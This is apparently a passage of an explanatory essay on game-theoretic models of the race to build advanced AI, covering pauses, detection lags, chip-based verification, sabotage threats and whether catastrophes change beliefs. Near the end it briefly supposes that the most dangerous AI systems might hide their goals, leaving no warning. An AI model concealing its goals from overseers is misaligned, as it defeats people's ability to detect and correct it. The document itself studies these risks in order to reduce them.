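An event that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 makes pacing possible, but firms that were already racing may keep racing. If a second event raises the estimate to 1.2, racing unconditionally is no longer a best response. A warning shot could therefore seem to have failed even though it made an agreement possible. The firms would still need a way to switch from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one.

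The unit of time in these figures is arbitrary. If it is a decade, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the boundaries are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. Racing adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's own profits and takes 10 points off its rival's. The boundaries rise in proportion to these effects, so during a boom, firms would have to think the hazard extremely high before fear alone slowed them down. If racing added 100 points a year and took off 50, racing would be the only equilibrium until the firms put the hazard at 25% a year, and would remain an equilibrium up to 50%.

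A catastrophe can also change beliefs about how fast safety research is advancing. If it raised the estimated hazard from 0.4 to 0.7 but also showed that safety was advancing at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would rise to 0.8 and 1.6. Only racing would then be an equilibrium, despite the higher hazard, because firms would give up too much growth by waiting for safety research.

Assuming that a disaster ends all profits makes restraint look easier than it would be if firms expected to survive the next one too. If each disaster instead destroyed half of both firms' future profits and left them free to continue, a hazard of 1.2 would affect their choices only as much as a hazard of 0.6 does in the original model, so racing would again be an equilibrium.

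As in the moratorium model, both players also have to draw the same lesson from the catastrophe. If the firms were tied and one put the hazard at 1.2 while the other still put it at 0.4, both would race. The disagreement is less of a problem if the more worried firm has a lead, because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up.

### Restraint that comes too late

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may be too far above the threshold to benefit from a pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that existing capabilities remain dangerous during a pause, so a pause removes the danger only once safety has caught up with those capabilities.

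If two level firms are a distance D above the threshold, the pause lasts D/g. During that time, they earn their current profits without growth and face the hazard. With a constant hazard, each firm's payoff from pausing and then pacing is

(1 − q)/(r + λ) + q/[r − g(α − β)], where q = e^(−(r + λ)D/g).

Racing for ever gives

1/(r − α + β + λ).

With r = 3, λ = 0.9 and the other values as before, racing is worth 0.345. Pausing is worth 0.354 at a distance of 0.05 but only 0.322 at a distance of 0.1. The two are equal at a distance of about 0.062, so level firms pause if they are closer to the threshold than that and race if they are further above it. If the unit of time is a decade, that distance is about seven and a half months of full-speed development, and the longest pause the firms would accept is about 15 months.

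Beyond the limit, better communication between the firms would not produce a pause, because each would earn more if both raced than if both paused. Society might still have a strong interest in a pause, since it would bear losses that the firms ignore, but someone would have to impose it on them.

This problem is especially relevant after a catastrophe, because in the model a disaster can happen only when the frontier is already above the threshold. Survivors who keep the same systems therefore always start where pausing may not be in their interest.

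For example, suppose that two firms both start at the threshold, estimate the hazard at 0.4, and race. The unit of time is again a decade. If a disaster happens after one year, they are 0.05 above the threshold. If it raises their estimate to 0.7, they keep racing, because the limit at that hazard is about 0.035. If it raises their estimate to 1.2, the limit is about 0.093, so they stop for a year. If the same disaster had happened after two years, they would have been 0.1 above the threshold and would have kept racing even with an estimate of 1.2.

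More fear extends the limit only up to a point.

| Constant hazard | Furthest distance at which level firms pause |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 |
| 1.2 | 0.093 |
| 4.7 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.151 |

When the hazard is very high, disaster will probably strike before the pause ends, so a firm that cares only about profit would rather earn what it can in the meantime.

Faster safety research extends the limit and slows racing firms' movement away from the threshold. At a hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 extends the limit from 0.062 to about 0.166. Firms that start level on the threshold would then need more than eight years to pass the limit, instead of about 15 months.

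The limit is so low partly because a constant hazard makes racing further ahead no more dangerous than standing still. If the hazard rose in proportion to distance, with the same effective hazard of 0.9, the limit would be about 0.65, roughly ten times the limit under a constant hazard. Whether a survived catastrophe comes too late for voluntary restraint therefore depends on how quickly danger grows with capability, which the model assumes rather than explains.

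Unlike these firms, real companies could also withdraw the systems that caused the disaster and go back to weaker ones, which would immediately bring the frontier closer to the threshold. This would cost them revenue and would not erase what they had learned, but it could make a pause worthwhile when simply stopping development would not.

### More competitors

The model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens when a third company sees the others slow down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, allow for different numbers of firms and let each firm produce its own safety. Every firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

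Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and with a higher risk of doom. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work.

This reverses the result of Polborn's 2025 model, in which the danger was greatest with two rivals. The results differ because extra firms in the newer model draw resources away from safety. That assumption seems closer to how AI companies compete, since they use the same chips and researchers for safety and development. But the two models together show that the effect of breaking up or merging AI companies after a catastrophe depends on how those companies produce safety.

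Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, because losing to a careless rival would be even worse than winning, as in Tan's suicide region. Unlike in Tan's model, the firms choose how safe to be, and the number of competitors influences that choice.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A government that responded to a catastrophe by limiting every company's computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

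### Committing to be careful

A firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to develop AI more carefully. UChicago Harris reports that if the commitment is credible, competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

A simple game, similar to the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but with different equations, shows how this can work. Two firms each put a share s of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the two firms' total speed, and a winner that chose s causes a catastrophe with probability s. Each firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if its rival wins safely, and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

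| | A's share for speed | B's share for speed | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A commits to 10% | 10% | 15.5% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| A rule holds both to 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

B slows down because it can now go slower and still have a good chance of winning, and each further shortcut still puts it at risk. A wins less often, but gains more from B's added caution than it loses.

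A's commitment has to be binding, because once B has settled on 15.5%, A would do best to go back up to about 18%. If B expects this, it won't slow down as much in response to the announcement. A can also slow down too much. A commitment to 5% would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 10% but leave A with 0.18, less than it would get with no commitment.

B gains far more than A, so each firm would like the other to slow down first. Surviving a catastrophe could make slowing down first more attractive by showing the firms how much they would lose in another one. If the firms lost nothing in a catastrophe except the winner's prize, each would put a third of its resources into speed, and a firm that halved that share would reduce its payoff from 0.333 to 0.315. If each firm also lost 1 unit of payoff in a catastrophe, halving the share would raise the firm's payoff.

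In the small game, firms settle on intermediate speeds, and each firm's best speed falls when its rival slows down. This is more encouraging than the failed slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the rival kept racing. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two boundaries, a firm's best response may be to race at full speed until it expects the other to pace as well. A company considering slowing down first after a catastrophe would need to know how its rivals would respond.

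When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down only a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. When one lab adopts the research share that would be best for the group, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. With some kinds of prize, rivals may not slow down in response at all.

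Gan studies the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

That rule would be much stricter than a slight slowdown. By Gan's formula, firms that took 69 months at a constant research share would devote only about 0.06% of their computing power to research, compared with 50% in the race. The amount of research would still grow, since total computing power doubles every six months, but the rule would be close to a moratorium at the start. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

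Gan attributes most of the extra speed to the contest for the prize. Racing labs in the model behave as if they would accept a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and each lab's counting only a third of the danger it creates explain just 0.75 points of that. However, Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50% on research, which means that anything the other motives don't explain is attributed to the contest. If labs also race for other reasons, such as overconfidence about safety, the contest matters less than this suggests.

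In this model, voluntary commitments to safety work help less than commitments on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, includes safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Even if every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

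Labs could also remove the reward for speed by publishing every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others, so that lab would bear the full danger its work added. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone limiting their speed. In practice, publication takes time, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

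## Whether a rival's breach can be seen and answered

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A catastrophe might lead many more people to want a pause without making one easier to enforce.

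How much monitoring a ban needs depends on the game. It needs none if each side would stop even while its rival raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint lasts only if each side would notice the other's breach in time to respond. In a trust game, each side only needs enough monitoring to be reassured that the other has stopped.

Even imperfect monitoring can provide that reassurance. In the earlier example where the next disaster brings a loss of 30, a state does better by stopping if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has stopped. Suppose it puts the chance at 25%, and an inspection would expose a racing rival 60% of the time and never wrongly flag one that has stopped. If the inspection finds no breach, the state's estimate rises to about 45%, which is high enough to make stopping the better choice.

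### Progress hidden inside a firm

AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than any they have released, so their rivals learn of advances after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model of two firms that can race or pace. Each new capability stays hidden for a lag L, and it earns money and creates danger only once it becomes public. A firm that breaks a shared pace can therefore race for a period L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now moving at full speed.

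Let B(L) be the payoff from breaking the pace. For a constant hazard λ, Fudenberg and Koh's formula simplifies to a weighted average:

B(L) = (1 − w)/a + w/b, with w = e^(−aL),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The cheat would get 1/a if its rival never found out, and 1/b if both raced from the start. A longer lag moves weight from 1/b to 1/a. Pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)], and it is stable as long as B(L) is no higher than that.

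With the same made-up values as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), the payoff from pacing is 0.400 at every hazard. The other payoffs and the longest lag at which pacing is stable are as follows.

| Hazard | Racing, never noticed | Both race | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.435 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
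| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | No limit |

If the unit of time is a decade, a rise in the estimated hazard from 6% to 9% a year lengthens the tolerable detection lag from about ten months to six years. Weaker monitoring is enough when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats can expect less time to benefit from its lead. At a hazard of 10% a year or more, a firm would keep to the agreed pace even if its rival could never detect a breach. Below 5% a year, even immediate detection would not deter it from cheating.

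A catastrophe could also lengthen the lag, because firms afraid of lawsuits might test new systems in-house for longer before releasing them. Suppose the estimated hazard rose from 6% to 7% a year while the usual delay before release grew from six months to thirty. Pacing would have been stable before the catastrophe but not after it, because at 7% the firms can tolerate a delay of only about 24 months.

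Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This shortens the time a firm can race unseen. Such disclosure may matter more than the model implies, because a real firm can use a hidden system to speed up its own research. But a hidden system can also cause a disaster before its release, which makes cheating less attractive.

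### Seeing that a rival has stopped

A firm that stops first needs its rival to notice, because otherwise the rival will carry on. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped, but each notices the other's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, racing for ever can be an equilibrium, even where both firms would have stopped if each could see at once that the other had.

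Stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival takes a long time to notice. In one example, a disaster would strike racing firms after one unit of time on average, yet stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average delay is below 15 units. At 15 units, there is only a 1-in-16 chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes. Such a small chance can be enough because these firms are very patient. A future in which both have stopped is worth about ten times a firm's current rate of profit, while racing for ever is worth about 1.2 times that rate. If the hazard doubled, the firms could tolerate an average delay of 35 units.

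Faster detection can occasionally make things worse. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If detection is fast, a firm may prefer to race until it sees that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In the same example, with only an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the firms can agree to stop together if the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units. Between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster strikes. Below 0.56, stopping first is the better choice because a rational rival will quickly follow. The problem arises only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%, so it is a weak argument against monitoring in general.

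Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how countries choose how safe to be when they have different information about one another's capabilities, and how the risk depends on how decisive the race is. One reason for concern is that teams in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues took more risk when they could see each other's capabilities.

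Those teams chose their safety levels once and could not respond to each other's choices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and seeing each other's actions usually helps them. After a catastrophe, governments might therefore do more good by showing one another that they have stopped development than by publishing how advanced their systems are.

### The time left to respond

Detecting a breach immediately doesn't help if the cheater can win before anyone responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause. Countries keep installing chips while development is paused, so a country that breaks the pause in its second year can advance faster than one that breaks it in its first. In the paper's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years.

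The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter a breach. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the cost of sufficient monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is stable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
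| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never stable |

If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Some proposals call for a much longer pause. In Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The dates in the table depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they cannot show whether a five-year pause would fail. But a long pause becomes harder to police if chips keep accumulating, though a limit on chip production would presumably slow this. A catastrophe could also make the pause last longer, because each country would value it more and be willing to pay for more monitoring.

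### Checking an agreement through the chips

Countries might be able to build monitoring into their AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip. The processor could prove to other countries how the chip had been used, or prevent uses that break agreed rules.

They use a simple two-player game to work out when such an agreement would last. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the other notices after a while and also abandons the agreement, which starts an unrestricted race. Winning the race is worth U, and both losing it and a catastrophe that harms everyone are worth 0. Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and let q be the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. A cheat gets U only if it wins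 and there is no catastrophe, so it expects U(1 − d)q. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1, or

q < 1/[U(1 − d)].

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume a prize of at most 1.5 and at least a 10% chance of doom. The agreement is then stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. This limit rises as the race looks more dangerous.

| Perceived chance of doom | Limit on q if winning is worth 1.5 | Limit on q if winning is worth 2 |
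|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 63% |
| 30% | 95% | 71% |
| 40% | No limit | 83% |

With a prize of 1.5, the limit disappears once the chance of doom passes one-third, because even a cheat certain to win the race would expect less than 1. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, where U is the prize, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U.) A catastrophe that raised the perceived chance of doom from 10% to 30% would therefore let the agreement survive much slower detection.

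Better monitoring cannot stabilize an agreement if the prize for winning is too large. Even very fast detection leaves a cheat with roughly an even chance of winning, so the agreement can be stable only if U(1 − d) is below 2, where U is the value of winning relative to cooperation and d is the chance of doom. At a 10% chance of doom, this rules out agreements between countries that value winning at more than about 2.2 times cooperation. Aarne and Petrie accept that U might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity. They use 1.5 because states may care much less about further gains than about keeping what they have.

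The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, although Aarne and Petrie say that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If losing were worth half as much as cooperation, the limit of 74% would fall to 61%.

A country that is ahead may refuse to join an agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning the race, the prize is worth 1.5 and the chance of doom is 10%, its expected payoff is 1.08 outside the agreement and 1 inside it. It would join if it put the chance of doom above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to it by more than 8%.

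If the chips are used only to verify what countries do, every country keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so one breach could lead to a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules make a breach harder, but a country that broke the rules anyway would have a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

Aarne and Petrie also describe how such chips might come into use after a serious incident that convinced everyone of the danger but left its extent unclear. Countries would pause frontier research, and the new chips would at first run only work that inspectors had approved. The rules would loosen as people learned which uses were safe. The moratorium could therefore end gradually, but countries would still need to deal with the older chips that lacked the new processors.

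### Sabotage as a punishment

In most of these models, a country punishes a breach by joining the race, which may be too late if the cheat is about to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more direct threat, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each country holds back because its rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give it a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines this under the name Threat of Sabotage.

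The threat of sabotage deters cheating by reducing what a state can expect to gain from it. In the first table of payoffs, a state gets 6 by keeping to a ban and 8 by cheating. If successful sabotage would leave a cheating state with 0, a 25% chance of success is enough to deter it. Sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. A state that would get 100 by winning is deterred only if it expects sabotage to succeed at least 94% of the time. The threat is also weaker if rivals might mistakenly attack a state that has kept to the ban, because the state then has less reason to comply.

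The threat also has to be credible, meaning the injured state would want to carry it out. Suppose sabotage is certain to restore the ban, worth 6, but leads to retaliation that lowers the state's payoff by K. In the first table, the injured state would otherwise join the race and get 1, so it would choose sabotage only if K were below 5. If the loss from the next disaster were 30, joining the race would yield −5, and the state would choose sabotage for any K below 11. If the loss were 50, it would do so for any K below 16. A frightening catastrophe would therefore make the threat more credible, as long as it didn't also increase the expected losses from a conflict.

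*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar argument without the numbers. Leaders might be unwilling to use military force against another country's AI projects, but those worried enough to restrain their own development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This is plausible if the target is a small country that could do little to retaliate, but less convincing if it is a nuclear power, because a government could be terrified of AI and still think that a war would be worse.

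Barnett and Scher have two main objections to relying on sabotage. First, it works only if countries can see and reach their rivals' projects, so security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states watch and interfere. Countries can probably see rival projects now, because training a leading system takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Second, sabotage could escalate into war, a risk they rate as high. They favour an internationally agreed halt, so they are not neutral judges, but they think threats of sabotage could slow development and might lead to a verified agreement.

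### Whether governments could still restrain their own firms

A treaty achieves little if the governments that sign it cannot control their own companies. In the earlier example with two firms, a fine of 4 made both stop, but that assumed the government would always catch a firm that raced. If it catches a racing firm with probability c, the expected fine is 4c. When c is above 75%, each firm will stop regardless of what its rival does. Between 50% and 75%, the firms are in a trust game, and below 50%, they both race.

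Audits without penalties do not change these payoffs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties. An audit might reveal a breach, but any punishment would have to come from outside the accord.

Barnett asks how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. He starts from a system in which governments ban training above a certain amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. He then identifies 15 developments that could make the system fail and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

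| How hard it would be to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need less training; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of models that can operate without humans |
| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chips; training spread across many sites; failure to restrict research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
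| Reversible | Loss of trust in chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept verification; a lack of deterrence |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a catastrophe would help with some problems much more than others. It could turn voters against AI companies or persuade governments to accept inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. But political will could not undo an algorithmic discovery or recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

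A released model is hard to control because running it takes only a few specialised chips, whereas training it may have taken 10,000 to 100,000. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the largest models with openly available weights take up about one terabyte. If a catastrophe involved a released model, a government could ban all further training and still not remove the cause.

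Keeping the weights private makes control easier, but it is still difficult. Companies make many copies of a model during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments need to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that could greatly help to build such a model.

More efficient algorithms cause a slower version of the same problem. Estimates of how quickly they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. A ban with a fixed limit would gradually stop working, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

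Governments could prepare without slowing development much. Barnett recommends that they track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, require companies to report their systems' capabilities, and possibly station inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. He thinks they should start early because nobody knows where the points of no return are.

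This advice conflicts with one way of slowing the race in Gan's model, which is for all labs to publish their capability findings immediately. Even without the weights, published findings would help anyone with enough chips build similar systems. A government that encouraged publication to slow the race could find it harder to enforce a ban later.

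## Whether surviving a disaster changes what players believe and choose

How much survivors learn from a catastrophe depends on what they believed beforehand. Two rivals can watch the same event and still estimate the risk differently, which gives them different reasons to stop developing AI.

### One catastrophe, two sets of beliefs

Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is either 10% or 1%. A worried player gives the high figure a probability of 30%, and a sceptical player gives it 5%. A catastrophe is ten times as likely if the high figure is right, so when one happens, each player uses Bayes' theorem and multiplies their odds on that figure by ten. The worried player's odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, or a probability of 81%. The sceptical player's odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or 34%.

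A player's expected yearly risk is the average of 10% and 1%, weighted by these probabilities. (All the figures here are this text's own calculations.)

| | Before | After one catastrophe | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried player's belief in the high figure | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| Worried player's expected yearly risk | 3.7% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| Sceptical player's belief in the high figure | 5% | 34% | 84% |
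| Sceptical player's expected yearly risk | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.6% |

The first catastrophe raises both players' estimates of the risk, but it also widens the gap between those estimates from about two percentage points to about four. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing was the only equilibrium below a hazard of 5% a year, while pacing was also possible between 5% and 10%. If two level firms treated their expected risks as the hazard, the wider gap could put the worried firm above 5% and the sceptical firm below it. The worried firm would then pace as long as its rival did, but the sceptical firm would race regardless, so both would race. After a second catastrophe, both estimates would be high enough for pacing.

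An investigation might raise the sceptical player's expected risk above 5% without a second catastrophe. The player would have to raise the probability it gives the high figure from 34% to about 44%. That would take findings only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low.

The effect of a catastrophe on players' beliefs also fades. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the risk is low, so each quiet year reduces the odds that the high figure is correct by about 9%. After 24 quiet years, both players would roughly return to their original beliefs. Real players might do so sooner, because developers could claim that evidence about old systems doesn't apply to new ones.

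### How the lesson can weaken or reverse

Survivors may disagree about whether AI caused the disaster. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the user lc, imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the control systems, while others blame terrorists, human hackers or poor security. A year later, the case that an AI did it is fairly convincing, but the story is no longer news and nobody knows which AI was responsible.

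Suppose other causes would produce a similar disaster in 3% of years, and players cannot tell what caused the one they survived. The disaster is then only 3.25 times (13/4) as likely if the risk from AI is high as if it is low. The worried player's expected risk would rise to 6.2% instead of 8.3%, and the sceptical player's to 2.3% instead of 4.1%.

Even if everyone agrees that AI caused a disaster, they may blame the developer instead of the technology. A rival that considers itself more careful could then lower its estimate of the developer's safety without changing its estimate of its own. In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, this would give the rival more reason to hurry. For example, the rival might put its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and lower its estimate of the developer's chance from 78% to 60%. If a disaster means a loss of 100, the rival's "saviour premium",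 the difference between the two chances multiplied by that loss, would rise from 2 to 20.

Survival itself may be reassuring. Another commenter on lc's post suggests that people might treat the first AI disaster as an upper limit on how bad later ones could be. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that 90% of AI catastrophes are terminal or that 10% are. After surviving one, it gives the first possibility a probability of only 10%, and its estimate that the next catastrophe would be terminal falls from 50% to 18%. The worried player now expects catastrophes more than twice as often as before, but its estimate of the yearly risk of a terminal one falls from about 1.9% to 1.5%. (Whether this reasoning is sound is disputed, because nobody would be left to observe a terminal catastrophe.)

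A damaged society may also learn the right lesson but be unable to act on it. In the earlier example with two firms and a fine of 4 for racing, both firms stopped if the government caught more than 75% of breaches. If a catastrophe reduced the detection rate from 80% to 40%, both would race. If it also raised the loss from the next disaster from 10 to 15, the firms would be in a trust game, so they could restrain themselves but might not. A pandemic could weaken enforcement in this way, since it would occupy governments for years without necessarily harming data centres.

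### The dispute over warning shots

Tan doubts that warning shots would lead to restraint, because a larger shared loss can leave the race unchanged. People who study AI risk also disagree about whether warning shots would lead to restraint for less formal reasons, mostly about politics.

lc was answering the argument that governments would shrug off an AI disaster because they did so little to prepare for another pandemic after Covid. lc thinks the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a better comparison, since it led to regulation that made new American reactors uneconomic even though it did not conclusively kill anyone. A pandemic seems like an act of nature, whereas the public could blame an AI disaster on a large technology company. lc expects the company at fault to close its AI research at the very least, and Congress to create a regulator like the one for medicines.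 Much of the response would be clumsy, but it would still make AI research far more expensive.

This is mainly an argument about what a government would do to its own firms. Public anger can change the payoffs of companies under one government without changing the game between two governments. One commenter noted that preventing a meltdown in the United States only requires American rules. They still expected a large AI disaster to produce strong rules and international agreements, but thought that small disasters were more likely and would not be enough. lc, replying to someone else, argued that national rules could slow research a great deal if all the relevant researchers were residents or citizens of the United States or Britain, and that projects that moved abroad would lose funding from companies such as Google. The condition about researchers was easier to accept in 2022 than it is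 now that Alibaba, a Chinese company, is also pursuing superintelligence.

Another commenter noted that nuclear regulation restricted civilian power but had little effect on the military. By analogy, a government might stop the public from buying AI chips while leading laboratories continued to develop AI.

Rob Bensinger, who also works on AI risk, told lc that the post's title was too confident. He thinks a warning shot could plausibly either delay or hasten advanced AI. He is more confident that it would not take a civilisation from failing badly at AI safety to handling it reasonably well, unless that civilisation was already close to success. lc agreed with this, and research can be curtailed and still end in disaster, so the two disagree less than the title suggests.

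A warning shot could make the race worse in several ways. The strictest rules might fall on the most careful developers because they work in countries that regulate. Frightened governments might quickly adopt bad rules that are hard to undo, or conclude that AI is powerful enough to be worth far more investment. In the RAND model, increasing the loss caused by acceleration from 1 to 3 ended the prisoner's dilemma when arriving first was worth 8 more than arriving second. If the same catastrophe also doubled that difference to 16, a country would gain 0.25 × 16 = 4 by accelerating and lose 3, so the dilemma would remain.

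Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a warning shot would be useful only to people who had prepared for it. They make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any survivable disaster to come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, so they think people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the problem was misuse and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

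Yudkowsky and Soares also read Covid differently from lc. They think even a small chance that a laboratory leak started the pandemic, which scientists still debate, should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yet such research was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025. Covid supports their point about preparation and also lc's point about blame, because its uncertain origin gave the public no clear culprit.

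Yudkowsky and Soares's more hopeful example is the American invasion of Iraq. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had little to do with Iraq, but some officials already wanted to topple its government and used the attacks to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in several governments already had the plan ready. The disaster would give them that opportunity even if it taught nobody anything accurate about superintelligence.

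Others think politicians would treat AI as seriously as a possible war, even without a disaster, once they understood that a single AI failure could kill them along with everyone else. They could wait for many past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete disarmament. But they never agreed on the details, and each built thousands of warheads. Leaders who feel personally threatened may therefore be in a trust game instead of a prisoner's dilemma and still fail to cooperate.

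Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small accidents might make a ban less likely by keeping the public complacent, so it could be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm in this way for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary.

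They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss an accident that killed a few people as a fixable glitch, while an accident severe enough to convince everyone might come too late. If the most dangerous systems hid their goals, there might be no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to use it convincingly.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use the anger that rapid automation could cause to build support for a ban. Companies cannot easily explain away mass unemployment as a glitch, and labour movements could press for a ban in many countries at once. But the plan might involve allowing or even speeding up job losses, which Sterri and Skjelbred admit is ethically dubious. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder.

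### Groups that must prevent a loss together

Laboratory experiments can show whether fear of a shared loss makes people cooperate, though they cannot settle what governments would do. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they lost that money with a probability they had known from the start.

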